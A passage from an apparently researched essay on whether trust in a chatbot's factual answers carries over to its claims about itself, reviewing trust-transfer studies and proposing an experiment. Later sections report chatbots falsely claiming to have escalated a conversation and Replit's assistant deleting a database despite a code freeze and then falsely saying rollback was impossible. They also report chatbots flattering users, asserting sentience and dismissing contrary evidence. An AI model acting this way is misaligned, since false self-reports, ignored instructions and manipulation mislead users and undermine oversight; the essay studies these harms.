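| Opposed, 80 percent accurate | 63 and 62 | 24% and 23% |
| Opposed, 50 percent accurate | 56 and 58 | 13% and 18% |

With no preference, participants would have chosen each source 25 percent of the time. Accuracy had some influence, but in both experiments participants rated the like-minded guesser as better at judging shapes than the accurate opponent, even though they had watched each of them judge about twenty shapes and had learned the right answers. In the first experiment, they also consulted the guesser more often. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

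After the learning stage, Marks and colleagues kept only participants who could reliably tell which sources shared their politics (97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second). The effect could be weaker among people who can't tell.

The direction of the effect matters more for chatbot users. Participants thought a source was more skilled when it agreed with them, whereas a user who believes a chatbot's account of its honesty because it answers factual questions well would be inferring character from skill. Marks and colleagues tested something closer to this by asking whether sources that were good at shapes seemed more similar to the participant, and found that overall they did not. In the first experiment, accuracy raised the perceived similarity of like-minded sources by 4 points out of 100 and had no significant effect for opposed ones. Similarity is not honesty, and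 participants could see how often a source agreed with them, so its skill had little room to influence their similarity ratings. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that competence affects judgments of other traits as easily as liking does.

### When one failure spreads

Research on machines began with pilots and drivers, who rely on many automated devices at once. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *component-specific trust* from *system-wide trust*. If a car's adaptive cruise control fails, a driver with component-specific trust distrusts only the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also distrusts the car's other automated systems.

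*System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009) compared trusting a set of automated aids as a whole with trusting each aid separately. Participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults, with an automated aid advising them on each gauge. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the aids as 100, 85 or 75 percent reliable. When one aid was unreliable, participants also trusted the reliable one less.

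With only two gauges, the bad aid was half the system, so treating the whole system as doubtful was only a slight exaggeration. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and found a similar effect. Another team that included Rice used eight gauges, with a single aid that was 70 percent reliable in some conditions, and trust still fell across the system. False alarms spread distrust more strongly than missed faults did.

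In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) combined aids that were 70 and 100 percent reliable on four gauges and gave some participants information and feedback about the aids. Those participants performed better overall, but how often they agreed with each aid showed that they still largely treated the aids as one system.

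People who treat a system as one thing might trust every part according to the system's average reliability. If one aid is 70 percent reliable and the others are 100 percent reliable, the average is 85 percent for two aids and about 96 percent for eight. Someone who averaged over eight aids would underrate each good one by only about 4 points but overrate the bad one by about 26. A chatbot with excellent factual answers and poor self-claims resembles the eight-aid system, so if people average, the main error would be too much trust in the self-claims. Alternatively, people might trust every part only as much as the worst one, as Rice and colleagues suggest when they write that operators who find one aid unreliable treat the others as unreliable too. A user who caught a chatbot in one false self-claim would then also start doubting its answers about chemistry. But most false self-claims go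 unnoticed, and a user who has seen no failures would trust everything under either rule. The published descriptions of these experiments emphasize lost trust in good aids, so they offer little direct evidence of extra trust in bad ones.

Rice and colleagues also tested whether distrust spreads when people only imagine a failure. They asked 94 Americans to picture a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the mishap, and to rate their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen in the seat. Another 120 people imagined a rental car, in some cases with a faulty low-fuel light. The researchers report lower trust in the other devices as well as in the one that failed. But their main statistical test pools all five devices, so the failed one accounts for part of the difference. Distrusting the other devices may also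 be reasonable, since an airline that neglects its masks may neglect its landing gear.

People who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail lost more trust in the other devices. This accounted for about a fifth of the variation, and it was the only predictor the researchers found among personal traits that included age, income, education and experience with automation. The result fits the idea that a bad feeling about one device spreads to others, although people who say failures annoy them might simply give lower ratings after reading about one.

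Distrust can even spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues report that *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated algorithms. They also describe experiments by Manoli and colleagues in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to all AIs, and did this more with AIs than with humans.

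Losing trust in a system's answers to one type of question can also lower trust in its answers to another. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had participants read questions together with a simulated system's answers and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look them up. In one experiment, some questions were trivia and others were math, and the system gave a run of confident but wrong answers to only one type. Bets on that type fell by 0.94 cents. Bets on the other type fell by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, although participants could see which type each question was.

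The system's stated confidence is the closest thing in these experiments to a claim about itself, because it is an estimate of its own chance of being right. The bets suggest that users who see these estimates fail on trivia also discount them on math. But users could see them fail only because the experiment revealed the answer a moment later. In the same paper, users reacted much less when the system was right but had expressed low confidence, so trust suffered most when the system was confident and wrong.

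### Resemblance and difficulty

When people trust a machine to do one task, that trust doesn't carry over equally to every other task. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) showed 32 people a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. The robot picked up objects or moved around a room, and the car parked or drove through traffic. Participants rated their trust in the machine to do three tasks on a scale from 1 to 7, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at related tasks, and then rated their trust again.

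After participants saw the household demonstrations, their trust in the robot on another task of the same category differed by 0.28 points from their trust on the task they had just seen. For a task of the other category, the difference was 1.78 points. The demonstrations also changed trust more within a category than across categories. Participants' reasons matched this pattern. One participant who had seen the robot pick up a bottle trusted it with a can of chips because the two had similar shapes.

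Soh and colleagues conclude that some trust also transferred between categories, because trust ratings in the other category changed by more than zero. This is weak evidence, because they measured the size of the change without regard to whether trust went up or down, and people rarely give the same rating twice. Some change would appear even if the demonstrations had taught participants nothing about the other category. Comparing the amount of change in the two categories is more reliable, since random variation should affect both.

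People's general trust in the robot correlated with their trust in it on particular tasks, which is better evidence of a shared component. The correlation was above 0.9 for tasks that matched the demonstrations in category and difficulty, and 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of a different category. General trust in a machine therefore partly predicts how much people will trust it on an unfamiliar task, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

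The strongest evidence that people generalize narrowly about language models comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024). Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics, literature and logic puzzles. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs produced no change. The researchers then trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates, concentrated the survey on those, and collected 18,972 responses in total.

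For new pairs, the trained model also predicted that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not change people's estimates for basic arithmetic, but that a wrong answer in chemistry would change their estimates for a question about metabolism. If people treat knowledge of sitcoms and skill at arithmetic as unrelated, they might well treat a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry and its honesty as unrelated too.

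But each estimate followed a single answer, and small changes in trust could add up over many answers. Someone whose confidence rises by a quarter of a point after each correct answer would probably report no change after the first, yet could be ten points more confident after the fortieth. Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants saw several glaring errors in a row, so a similar buildup may explain why their distrust carried over from trivia to math, while Vafa and colleagues found mostly no carryover.

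Vafa and colleagues' results also suggest that people generalize more from an AI system's failures than from its successes. Their trained model predicted that people would change their estimate 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent of the time after a correct one. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers trained the model on pairs they had chosen as likely to change people's minds, but the difference between the figures matches a pattern in the survey responses. Carryover should therefore be weaker for a user who sees almost only correct answers than the experiments on failure suggest.

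Difficulty also affected how trust carried over in Soh and colleagues' driving test. Among people who had watched a success, ratings for the task they saw differed by 1.25 points from those for an easier task and by 2.43 points from those for a harder one. Success at a hard task made them expect success at an easier one, but not the reverse. Failure at an easy task seemed to make people expect failure at a harder one, though that result was not statistically firm.

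Assuming that success at a hard task means success at an easier one is sensible for people and for many machines, but it can go wrong with language models, whose strengths don't follow the human order of difficulty. Some of Vafa and colleagues' respondents saw Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, solve an economics problem and became more confident that it could do a simple sum, which it then got wrong. Current models rarely fail at such sums, but people still make this assumption. In later experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, described in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people projected human ideas of difficulty onto a language model. They rated the model's accuracy lower after it missed an easy question than after it missed a hard one, according to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026).

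Better models can make this kind of overconfidence worse. Vafa and colleagues simulated users who rely on a model only where they expect it to be right. When mistakes did little harm, GPT-4 scored highest. When mistakes were so harmful that a user should want 99 percent confidence, it scored slightly below much weaker models, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the small model Alpaca. The difference is tiny and both models are old, but it is plausible that people overgeneralize more from a capable model because they see it succeed more often.

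The difficulty pattern suggests why trust in a chatbot's chemistry answers might carry over to its claims about itself, even though the subjects are so different. Most people find it much easier to say whether they ran a test or whether they tend to flatter others than to recall the boiling point of ethanol. A user who assumes the same of a chatbot would expect one that knows so much chemistry to know its own habits too. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments included a question of that kind, but researchers could easily test it by asking people how hard they think various questions are for a chatbot.

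People also start from different levels of trust for different jobs. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send email, for five everyday tasks. Students trusted the agent least when it wrote and sent an email to a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted to approve its actions beforehand (4.65). They did not react the same way when it checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, although the stakes were higher. The email seems to have bothered students because other people would see it and nobody could take it back.

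Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust by task rather than by agent. Trust levels did differ between tasks, but the researchers didn't vary how well the agent performed, so they couldn't see whether a failure at one task would have lowered trust in the others. A person can trust an agent more with timetables than with email and still trust it less with both after a bad mistake. In the survey *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), university students' trust varied from task to task, but those who trusted ChatGPT more on demanding or fact-based tasks also tended to trust it more overall.

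### One assistant, three tasks

To show that experience carries over, researchers have to vary how well a single assistant performs and then change the task. Biswas and colleagues did this with their simulated assistant, which was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. All 240 American participants did all three tasks, and equal numbers did them in each possible order.

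Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 rounds in all. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to be right next time. The researchers compared the last estimate in one task with the first estimate in the next, which participants made before seeing the assistant attempt the new task.

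This comparison produced the carryover of 3.0 points in ten in the main analysis and 4.3 in a simpler one. People may have applied their experience of one task to the next, but the same pattern would appear if more trusting people gave high numbers on every task. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation did start each task about 8 points more confident in the assistant. The main analysis gives each participant a personal baseline to account for such differences, but it assumes that this baseline is unrelated to the estimate carried over from the previous task, which is hard to believe.

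Two analyses in the paper's appendix help separate the effects of experience from those of personality. The first compares each participant only with themselves. If experience carries over, people should start a task with higher estimates when the previous task left them more confident. In this comparison, the carryover shrinks to 0.4 points for every ten, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the method probably understates the effect. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high estimate will tend to finish it high too, then start the third at a more normal level. This wrongly counts as a high belief that failed to carry over.

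The second analysis is more convincing because it replaces participants' estimates with the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task, which depended on the random task order and not on anyone's personality. Each 10 points of accuracy raised the next starting estimate by 0.9 points, a small but statistically clear effect. At that rate, someone coming from the task with 90 percent accuracy would start about 5 points higher than someone coming from the task with 30 percent accuracy.

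Participants' estimates moved less than the assistant's accuracy did, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the headline 3 points in ten. Still, a very large difference in performance had a small effect on what people expected next. Part of that effect may come from the tasks themselves, because the grammar task always had the poor assistant and the picture task always had the good one. The analysis also compares good records with bad ones, so it's unclear whether the good record raised expectations or the bad one lowered them.

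The practical effect would be smaller still. When participants' estimates of the assistant's accuracy were 10 points higher, their odds of handing it a question were roughly 20 percent higher. If that relationship is causal, a 5-point rise would increase someone's chance of relying on the assistant from 50 percent to about 52 percent. An individual user would not notice that difference, though a company with millions of users might.

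Biswas and colleagues also measured how fast people learned within a task. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe if the assistant's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. From this they calculated how firmly each person held the starting estimate, measured as a number of imaginary past answers, and how far Bayes' rule would then move it after each real answer. Suppose someone starts at 70 percent with a firmness equal to nine past answers. One wrong answer should lower the estimate by 70/10, or 7 points. Participants moved their estimates about half as far as the rule required, so this person's would drop by between 3 and 4 points.

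Slow learning limits how much trust a chatbot user can build from forty correct answers, which leaves less to carry over to a new task. But it also makes any expectation the user brings to that task last longer. If the user's starting estimate carries as much weight as ten past answers, ten new answers should close half the gap between that estimate and the assistant's observed accuracy. At half the learning speed, they would close about a quarter.

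Participants in this experiment could correct a mistaken expectation because they saw the right answer after every round. Most of the other experiments also provided feedback. Pilots in a simulator can learn that a gauge was fine, bettors learn whether the answer was right, and anyone can see a robot drop a bottle. A user who extends trust to an AI's claim that "I would never mislead you" gets no such feedback. Even a small carryover could therefore last indefinitely, whereas in the experiments further rounds would have gradually eliminated it.

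The experiments with gauges, robots and assistants also measured competence trust, not alignment trust. Soh and colleagues explicitly excluded alignment trust by assuming that robots do not deceive on purpose. Biswas and colleagues measured how trust carries over from one skill to another, and their results could therefore be a poor guide to how it carries over from skill to honesty. That carryover might be weaker, because grammar looks more like travel planning than like honesty, or it might be stronger, because users have no other evidence about the chatbot's honesty and may fall back on their general impression of the chatbot.

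## Does that trust reach what a chatbot says about itself?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the accuracy of a chatbot's factual answers and then measures how much people believe what it says about itself. Evidence on related questions gives some reason to doubt that people infer good character from accuracy alone. In well-documented cases, chatbots have made false claims about themselves to people who had come to rely on them, but in the two best-known of these, the user had already seen the system fail badly.

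### From competence to character

A user who concludes that a chatbot is honest with them because its answers are right is inferring character from competence. Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011) tested a version of this inference in *The good, the strong, and the accurate*. They showed 60 children aged three to five a video of two puppets. Half the children saw one puppet name four familiar objects correctly while the other called a car a spoon and a shoe a duck. The remaining children saw one puppet lift boxes and baskets that the other couldn't. The children then judged how good each puppet would be at five activities, including sharing cookies, and whether each was smart, strong and nice.

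Children who had seen a difference in strength favored the strong puppet on everything. They expected her to be smarter and nicer, to share more cookies and to know more about what animals eat. Children who had seen a difference in accuracy thought the accurate puppet was smarter and would be better at naming new objects, but they didn't think she was nicer or more generous, or even that she knew more about animals. On the two traits least related to what the children had seen, 66 percent of the strength group gave every possible point to the better puppet, compared with 24 percent of the accuracy group.

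So these children could show a halo effect, but accuracy seldom produced one. With 30 children in each group, the study could have missed a small effect of accuracy on judgments of niceness. Fusaro and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment by Patricia Brosseau-Liard and Susan Birch in which four-year-olds did not credit an accurate speaker with more kindness or general knowledge, though five-year-olds did credit her with more general knowledge.

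Other research suggests that children do sometimes generalize from a person's knowledge to unrelated traits. *The Development of Selective Trust*, a review by Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), cites studies in which young children expected knowledgeable people to be nice. It also describes an experiment in which children compared an accurate person with an inaccurate one. Unlike the children in the puppet study, they preferred the accurate person even for tasks that needed strength. When the same children compared a strong person with a knowledgeable one, they chose the person who suited the task.

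Hermes and colleagues explain this with two kinds of thinking. Children use a quick rule, trusting whoever seems better overall, and reason more slowly about who is good at what when the quick rule gives no answer. The researchers predict that adults who are rushed or distracted will fall back on the quick rule too. If they are right, chatbot users may be prone to it, because they hardly ever have to choose between a source that is good at facts and another that is good at describing itself, so nothing prompts them to think about the difference.

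Adults sometimes take competence as a sign of coldness, the opposite of a halo effect. Psychologists call this the *compensation effect*. *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment* (Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues, 2005) reports four studies of how judgments of competence affect judgments of warmth. In the basic design, as described in *You want to appear competent?* (Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt, 2009), participants read about actions that made one of two people or groups seem very competent and the other very incompetent, but revealed little about how warm either was. Participants rated the competent group as colder.

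The comparison seems to cause the reversal. When a separate group of people rated the same actions one at a time, they rated the competent actions as slightly warm. Judd and colleagues note that people often judge competent individuals to be warm as well, but that groups stereotyped as high in one trait are often stereotyped as low in the other. Someone who uses one chatbot might therefore think better of its character because it is accurate, while someone who compares two might decide that the more accurate one is cold.

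Kervyn and colleagues then tested what happens when people learn about both qualities. They gave 79 students descriptions of two groups, called Blue and Green. Some students read about a competent, cold group and an incompetent, warm one, while others read about one group that was better on both counts. Students rated the competent group as more competent when it was cold (2.9 on a scale from −4 to 4) than when it was warm (2.0), although its competent actions were equally impressive in both versions.

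All of this evidence concerns warmth, which isn't the same as honesty. A blunt expert can seem cold but honest. The students rated how caring, sociable, unfriendly and insensitive each group was, and in Mayer and colleagues' terms, warmth is closer to benevolence than to integrity. A good factual record might therefore add little credibility to a claim such as "I care about you." It might add more to "I would never mislead you," because giving true answers is part of being honest, and a user could easily see each true answer as an honest act.

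### What people made of advice from ChatGPT

The study closest to the missing experiment is about consciousness, not honesty. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) recruited 500 American adults and analyzed answers from 410, excluding most of the others for failing attention checks. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia or Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own.

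The advice really came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier. This let the researchers control the advice, but it also meant that it was no more accurate than the participants' own answers. The advice was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for participants on their own, and taking it barely changed their scores.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, to what extent ChatGPT had conscious experiences and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten of these states concerned *intelligence*, such as reasoning, memory and planning, and ten concerned *experience*, such as happiness, hope, fear and guilt. About half of the participants, chosen at random, gave these ratings before the quiz, and the rest gave them afterwards.

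On average, participants rated ChatGPT 59 for intelligence, 12 for experience and 22 for consciousness. When its advice contradicted their answer, they switched 58 percent of the time. Those who rated it higher on intelligence switched more often, while those who rated it higher on experience switched slightly less often. Consciousness ratings correlated at −0.10 with switching, and the data were about fifty times more probable if the two were unrelated than if they rose together.

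These results count against a simple halo effect, in which people's overall impression of a chatbot, good or bad, shapes all their judgments of it. With a halo effect, people who gave ChatGPT higher ratings for either intelligence or experience should have taken its advice more often. Instead, higher intelligence ratings predicted more switching, while higher experience ratings predicted less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a worse source of facts.

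The study rules out the idea that a single good impression, or halo, accounts for the whole pattern. A good impression needn't raise ratings for fear, guilt and resentment, but the ratings for experience mostly reflected pleasant states such as happiness, enjoyment and hope, which it should raise. There were still traces of a shared impression, since people who thought ChatGPT more intelligent also tended to think it somewhat more conscious.

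The study also found a hint of something closer to spillover. Participants who rated ChatGPT after taking its advice gave it 24 for consciousness, compared with 19 from those who rated it before. This difference is just significant by the conventional test (p = 0.045), but the researchers' Bayesian analysis is inconclusive. Its likelihood ratio of 0.76 means the data were about 1.3 times more probable if taking advice first made no difference. The differences for intelligence and experience were smaller.

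Even a reliable difference would not show that accuracy caused it, because both groups got the same mediocre advice. Spending time with a chatbot might be enough to produce the difference. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people attributed more mental capacities to ChatGPT after seeing just three of its answers.

The researchers found that participants who happened to receive better advice did not think more highly of ChatGPT. Even among those who gave their ratings after receiving the advice, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.06 with ratings of intelligence and 0.07 with ratings of experience. This is weak evidence against spillover, because the accuracy of the advice varied only by chance and the quiz as described never told participants which answers were right, so they had little way of noticing how good their advice was. They took slightly more of it in the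 second half than in the first, which suggests they hadn't learned that it was wrong more than a third of the time.

These ratings are also hard to read as belief in a self-claim, because ChatGPT claimed nothing about itself during the experiment. In 2024 it usually denied being conscious when asked, so someone who rated it as conscious more likely disbelieved what it said about itself than believed it. The 20 mental states did not include honesty, which matters most for reassurances.

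### Chatbots that claim to be conscious

Some chatbots claim to be conscious, and some users treat them as if they were. The most detailed record is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers chose people who had reported, or whose families had reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The figures therefore describe some very bad cases and can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

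In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, for example by professing emotions or announcing that it had awakened. On average, 21 percent of its messages in a log did this. All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, in an average of 21 percent of their messages. A language model classified the messages, and the researchers checked a sample.

The figure for chatbots is more reliable than the one for users. In the sample, people agreed with the model on 13 of the 14 messages it had flagged as chatbots claiming sentience, but on only 7 of the 12 it had flagged as users treating the chatbot as sentient. The model also flagged 37 percent of chatbot messages as containing claims about abilities, such as having sent a message or gained access to a system, but people agreed on only 5 of the 14 in the sample.

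These users had clearly come to accept some very strange claims that chatbots made about themselves, but a good factual record probably didn't lead them there. Many had received terrible factual answers. In one log, a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics convinced a user that they had invented a way to see into the future. In another, a chatbot compared its user to Einstein for supposedly discovering faster-than-light travel. However, these users had received a great deal of praise. About 65 percent of chatbot messages affirmed or encouraged the user, and 37 percent attributed some grand significance to the user or the conversation.

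Chatbots also tended to follow the user's lead in claiming sentience. The odds that a chatbot would claim sentience within the next three messages were 3.9 times the usual level when a user expressed romantic interest, and 2.3 times when a user treated it as a person. One user asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message into new conversations. The chatbot told the user that this had produced "emergent behavior." If the user took that as confirmation, they made the same mistake as Roxanne with her fuel gauge, because their own prompt had produced the evidence.

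Chatbots also influenced users. One user showed a chatbot articles and the opinions of acquaintances that cast doubt on its sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and convinced the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. Users can therefore keep believing a chatbot's account of itself despite evidence against it, at least when they are already deeply involved.

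Other users noticed that the chatbot's claims about itself were inconsistent. One complained that it sometimes said it had access to certain material and sometimes said it didn't, adding, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore." Inconsistency is one of the few signs of unreliability that a user can detect without logs or tests.

People's messages to a chatbot are also an uncertain guide to what they believe. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that someone who says "this chatbot is conscious" might have. They include pretending for some advantage, saying what seems expected, showing loyalty to a community of users, and playing along for enjoyment, as well as several kinds of belief and delusion. People can also *accept* a claim, using it as a premise in their plans without judging it to be true. Someone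 who says goodnight to a companion chatbot may have any of these attitudes.

In the worst of the 19 cases, users acted on what they said, so pretense is not a plausible explanation. But pretense can turn into belief over time. Moore and colleagues report that one participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

### Two false claims about what a system had done

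Claims about past actions are easier to study than claims about consciousness, because people can check them. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about three weeks developing a mathematical theory that ChatGPT encouraged him to see as revolutionary. He asked it many times whether the ideas were real, and it kept assuring him that they were. He then asked Google's Gemini, which told him that they almost certainly weren't. When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it admitted that the ideas weren't real. It also told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, and then that it had done so. OpenAI later confirmed that ChatGPT had no ability to report anything to the company.

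The order of events here rules out the simplest form of spillover, in which Brooks would have believed ChatGPT's claim about itself because he trusted its factual answers. When ChatGPT said that it had reported the conversation, he had just discovered that weeks of its answers were false. If he believed the claim anyway, something else must have made it believable. He also contacted OpenAI's support staff himself, which suggests that he didn't rely on the claim entirely.

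Brooks had used ChatGPT for everyday questions before discussing mathematics with it, and its useful answers may have made its praise of his theory more convincing. But whether a mathematical theory is sound is a factual question, so his trust would have spread from one kind of factual answer to another.

The events of the Replit incident happened in a similar order. Jason Lemkin had already complained that the coding assistant was inventing data and covering up bugs. It then deleted his database during a code freeze, despite instructions not to change anything. He already had good reason to doubt its competence when it falsely told him that a rollback was impossible.

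This claim is instructive because it was unflattering. A person who says "I have destroyed everything, and it can't be undone" is usually telling the truth, because people seldom exaggerate the damage they have done. The assistant had also run the commands itself, so it seemed to be in a position to know. Neither reason for believing the claim depends on the assistant having a good record. Both are reasonable when applied to people but may not hold for a language model, which can produce a confession, just like a reassurance, because it fits the conversation.

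The two claims differed most in how easily the user could check them. Lemkin could test the assistant's claim by attempting the rollback, although a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there. Brooks could not look inside OpenAI's review system. He could ask the company, but the obvious choice was to ask ChatGPT, which would repeat that it had filed the report.

### Other reasons to believe a self-claim

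Both incidents and the chat logs show that people can believe or act on what a chatbot says about itself for reasons unrelated to how accurate its factual answers have been. Anyone attributing such a belief to trust in those answers has to rule out the other reasons first.

Flattery is the most obvious alternative explanation for why users believe what a chatbot says about itself. A user has a motive to think a chatbot is honest if it has called them a genius, because the compliment means nothing otherwise. Consistent with this, people in Marks and colleagues' experiment with colored shapes overrated the skill of sources who agreed with them. If flattery is responsible, users' belief in a chatbot's claims about itself should rise with the amount of praise it gives, not the number of questions it answers correctly. The effects of praise and accuracy are hard to separate in ordinary use, because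 a helpful, accurate chatbot is usually pleasant too.

Confidence has a similar effect. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested 96 four- and five-year-olds and found that they preferred to believe a confident speaker over a hesitant one. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, older children increasingly sided with the hesitant one. So listeners can use past accuracy to correct for misplaced confidence, but only if they know the speaker's record. Someone who has never been able to check a chatbot's claims about itself can judge them only by tone, and chatbots can describe actions they never took as confidently as they state facts such as the boiling point of ethanol.

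People may also believe a chatbot's claims about itself because they believe claims by default. Hermes and colleagues describe three-year-olds who kept following an adult's directions to a hidden object after she had misled them eight times in a row. Adults are more skeptical, but most still start by assuming that a statement is true unless something makes them doubt it. If chatbot users do this, they would believe "I can't open web links" on their first day, before the chatbot had any track record.

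Finally, people may act on an assistant's report because they have no practical alternative. When the assistant is the only source of information about which commands it ran, the other choice may be to do nothing. Acting on the report is then acceptance in Peters's sense, and it can be sensible. It becomes harmful when an alternative exists and the assistant says that it doesn't, as Replit's assistant did.

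Spillover could still play a part, because a good record could strengthen each of these causes. For example, it could stop people from questioning a confident tone. But it's impossible to tell from case reports how much a good record adds, because nobody knows what Brooks or Lemkin would have believed if the same system had answered their earlier questions differently.

### The missing experiment

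To find out, researchers would need to vary the assistant's record on factual questions and hold everything else constant. The population quiz would be a good starting point, because few people have strong feelings about whether Colombia has more people than Germany, and hard questions look much like easy ones. Each participant would answer 40 questions with an assistant's help. Two groups would see the correct answer after each question. The assistant would get 38 right in one group and 24 in the other. A third group would never see the correct answers, which would show what people believe when they don't know the assistant's record.

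All participants should use the same real model. The researchers could produce good and poor records by choosing questions that it gets right or wrong, using an older model if a current one makes too few mistakes. Its answers should be equally short and confident in every group and contain no praise, so that tone and flattery couldn't explain a difference between groups.

Participants would then judge one aspect of the assistant's conduct by estimating how many of 100 correct answers it would abandon if users wrongly objected to them. The researchers would have measured the true number beforehand, much as Blandfort and Pawar measured sycophancy, and would pay participants more the closer their estimates came. Payment matters because what people say can differ from what they do. In Colombatto and colleagues' study, people who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general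 (a correlation of 0.25) but took no more of its advice. Participants who are paid for accuracy are also less likely to give estimates that express the pretense or politeness that Peters describes.

Before making their estimate, a third of each group would read a reassurance from the assistant, such as "I keep to correct answers when people push back." Another third would read an admission, such as "I often give up correct answers when people push back." The rest would read nothing about its conduct. This would make nine groups.

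The participants who read no statement by the assistant about itself are essential, because a good record might lead people to expect better conduct even without such a statement. They would be inferring character from competence, which doesn't require believing what the assistant says about itself. Credibility spillover would mean that the assistant's statement raises people's expectations more when its record is good.

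Testing an admission as well as a reassurance distinguishes spillover from a halo, which reassurances alone could not do. Users who simply think well of the assistant should readily believe that it stands firm but resist the idea that it gives in. If they see it as a credible source, they should believe it in both cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who read nothing expect it to abandon 40 answers out of 100. After a poor record, the reassurance might lower this to 35 and the admission raise it to 45. If a good record changed those figures to 20 and 60, that would be spillover. If it changed them to 20 and 42, that would be a halo, because the record would have made the assistant seem better without making it more believable.

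| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The record affects neither the estimates nor the influence of the statements | Trust in factual answers does not reach self-claims |
| A good record lowers every estimate by about the same amount, with or without a statement | People infer character from competence, but the assistant's word gains nothing |
| A good record gives both the reassurance and the admission more influence | Credibility spillover |
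| A good record gives the reassurance more influence and the admission less | A halo effect |
| A poor record weakens both statements, but a good one works no better than none | Distrust spreads to self-claims and trust does not |

More than one of these could be true. A good record might lower every estimate a little and also make the reassurance more persuasive, and the design would measure both effects.

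The experiment would need a lot of people. Biswas and colleagues' results imply that even a very large difference in accuracy changed expectations about the next task by only about 5 points out of 100. If estimates varied as much as the ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence did, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, each group would need roughly 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in a statement's influence, or about 7,000 people across nine groups. Asking everyone for an estimate both before and after they read the statement would reduce that number, but it might make the experiment's purpose obvious.

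The order of events could matter too, because many chatbots describe themselves at the start of a conversation, before the user has checked anything. In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) had two speakers give 42 five-year-olds conflicting meanings for a new word, and only afterwards revealed which speaker named familiar objects correctly. When the children then chose a meaning, 69 percent picked the one given by the speaker who had turned out to be reliable. In both cases the speakers were naming things, so the children had good reason to connect the two. After forty good answers, a user might likewise come to believe a chatbot's earlier claim to be honest, but with less reason. To test this, half of the participants could read the chatbot's statement about itself before the quiz.

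All participants should also estimate how often another company's assistant that they had not used would abandon correct answers. If a good record from the assistant they had used lowered their estimates for both assistants equally, it would have improved their opinion of AI in general, not of that assistant in particular.

A positive result would establish that spillover happens, but a null result would be harder to interpret, because a change too small to detect after half an hour and forty population questions could be substantial after a year of daily use and several thousand answers. A company that runs a chatbot could follow users for months, but to vary accuracy it would have to give some of them worse answers. More acceptably, it could show a random selection of users how accurate the assistant's past answers to them had been, and then ask how much they trust its claims about itself.

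## Can an interface keep trust within the right subject?

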